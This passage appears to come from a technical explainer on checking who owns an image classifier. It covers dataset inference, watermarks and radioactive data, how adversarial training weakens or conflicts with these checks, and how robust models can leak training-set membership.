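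The linear theory doesn't explain the experiment. According to the formula, false accusations become rarer as the owner reveals more images, but in the experiment, revealing more images made the false accusation more confident. Szyller and colleagues also prove, for deep networks, that models trained on the same kind of data have similar average margins. That makes two such models hard to tell apart, but it doesn't explain why an independent model should treat the private images differently from the public ones, since it was trained on neither. The two sets probably differed in some way other than membership, and the test detected that difference. Training the second network on more data or making it larger didn't remove the false accusations.

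### Conflicts with other ownership checks

An owner may want a model that is both robust and easy to identify. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out whether adversarial training interferes with dataset inference and two other ownership checks, both of which involve changing the training data.

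A watermark is a set of images, unrelated to the model's task, that the model learns to give prearranged labels. The watermark here had 100 images, such as traffic signs for a CIFAR-10 model. Radioactive data is a set of training images with imperceptible alterations. Here, 10% of the training set was altered. A model trained on the altered images should have a lower loss on them than on the unaltered versions, and the check measures this difference.

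| Data | Watermark labels matched, without → with adversarial training | Robust accuracy, without → with a watermark | Radioactive loss difference, without → with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% → 99% | 95% → 88% | 0.284 → 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% → 99% | 69% → 51% | 0.191 → 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% → 97% | 82% → 65% | 0.202 → 0.003 |

The watermark survived adversarial training but made the model less robust. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network represents the watermark images close to ordinary ones, so the watermark images' arbitrary labels make nearby mistakes easier to find. Applying adversarial training only to the ordinary images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to just 69% and lowered the share of matching watermark labels to 90%.

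The robust accuracies are hard to believe. The CIFAR-10 network was a small ResNet-20, yet its robust accuracy of 82% at a budget of 10/255 is well above RobustBench's record of 73.7% at the easier budget of 8/255. The attack almost certainly missed many adversarial examples. The drop of 17 points may still reflect a real conflict, but its true size is unknown.

Radioactive data failed completely. Its alterations come from a search much like the one used to create adversarial examples, and adversarial training replaces every training image with a freshly altered version. The model apparently learns to ignore the differences the check depends on. Marking 20% or 35% of the training images instead of 10% didn't help.

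Dataset inference seemed unaffected, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰ on all three datasets. This appears to contradict Szyller and Asokan's finding, probably because the test was fitted to a different kind of model in each experiment, although neither paper tests this explanation directly. Szyller and Asokan applied adversarial training to the owner's model, so their test was fitted to the boundary distances of private and public images on an adversarially trained model. In the other experiment, the test was fitted to a standard model and then applied to an adversarially trained one, whose boundary distances were not used in the fitting.

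It also limits what the favourable verdict means in practice, because an owner knows how the protected model was trained but not how a suspect model was. Szyller and Asokan themselves warned about false accusations. In their version of the split CIFAR-10 experiment, the test wrongly flagged the independent model with a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

### Detecting membership in the training set

Adversarial training can prevent these tests from identifying a model's origin, but it can also make the model leak more information about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal found that adversarially robust models can be more vulnerable to membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set.

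Robust overfitting leaves a model more robust on its training images than on new ones, which suggests a way to tell whether an image was in the training set. Suppose a model withstands an attack on 90% of its training images but only 50% of new images. Someone who guesses that an image was in the training set when the attack fails, and that it wasn't when the attack succeeds, would be right for 90% of training images and 50% of new ones. With equal numbers of each, the guesses would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

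Membership inference compares how one model behaves on different images, while fingerprinting compares how different models behave on the same images. Adversarial training can widen the gap between a model's behaviour on training images and on new ones, and also remove the shared weaknesses used to identify a copy. Lukas and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Song and colleagues'.

Dataset inference is harder to explain, because it is itself a membership test that pools many images and should have detected a stronger trace of the training set if adversarial training leaves one. It may have missed the trace because its blind walk measures distances in random directions, while adversarial training mainly protects training images in the directions an attacker would choose. The test was also fitted to a standard model. A version that was fitted to adversarially trained models and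 searched for the nearest boundary point might identify some of the models that Szyller and colleagues' test missed, though it would still need a way to avoid flagging independent ones.
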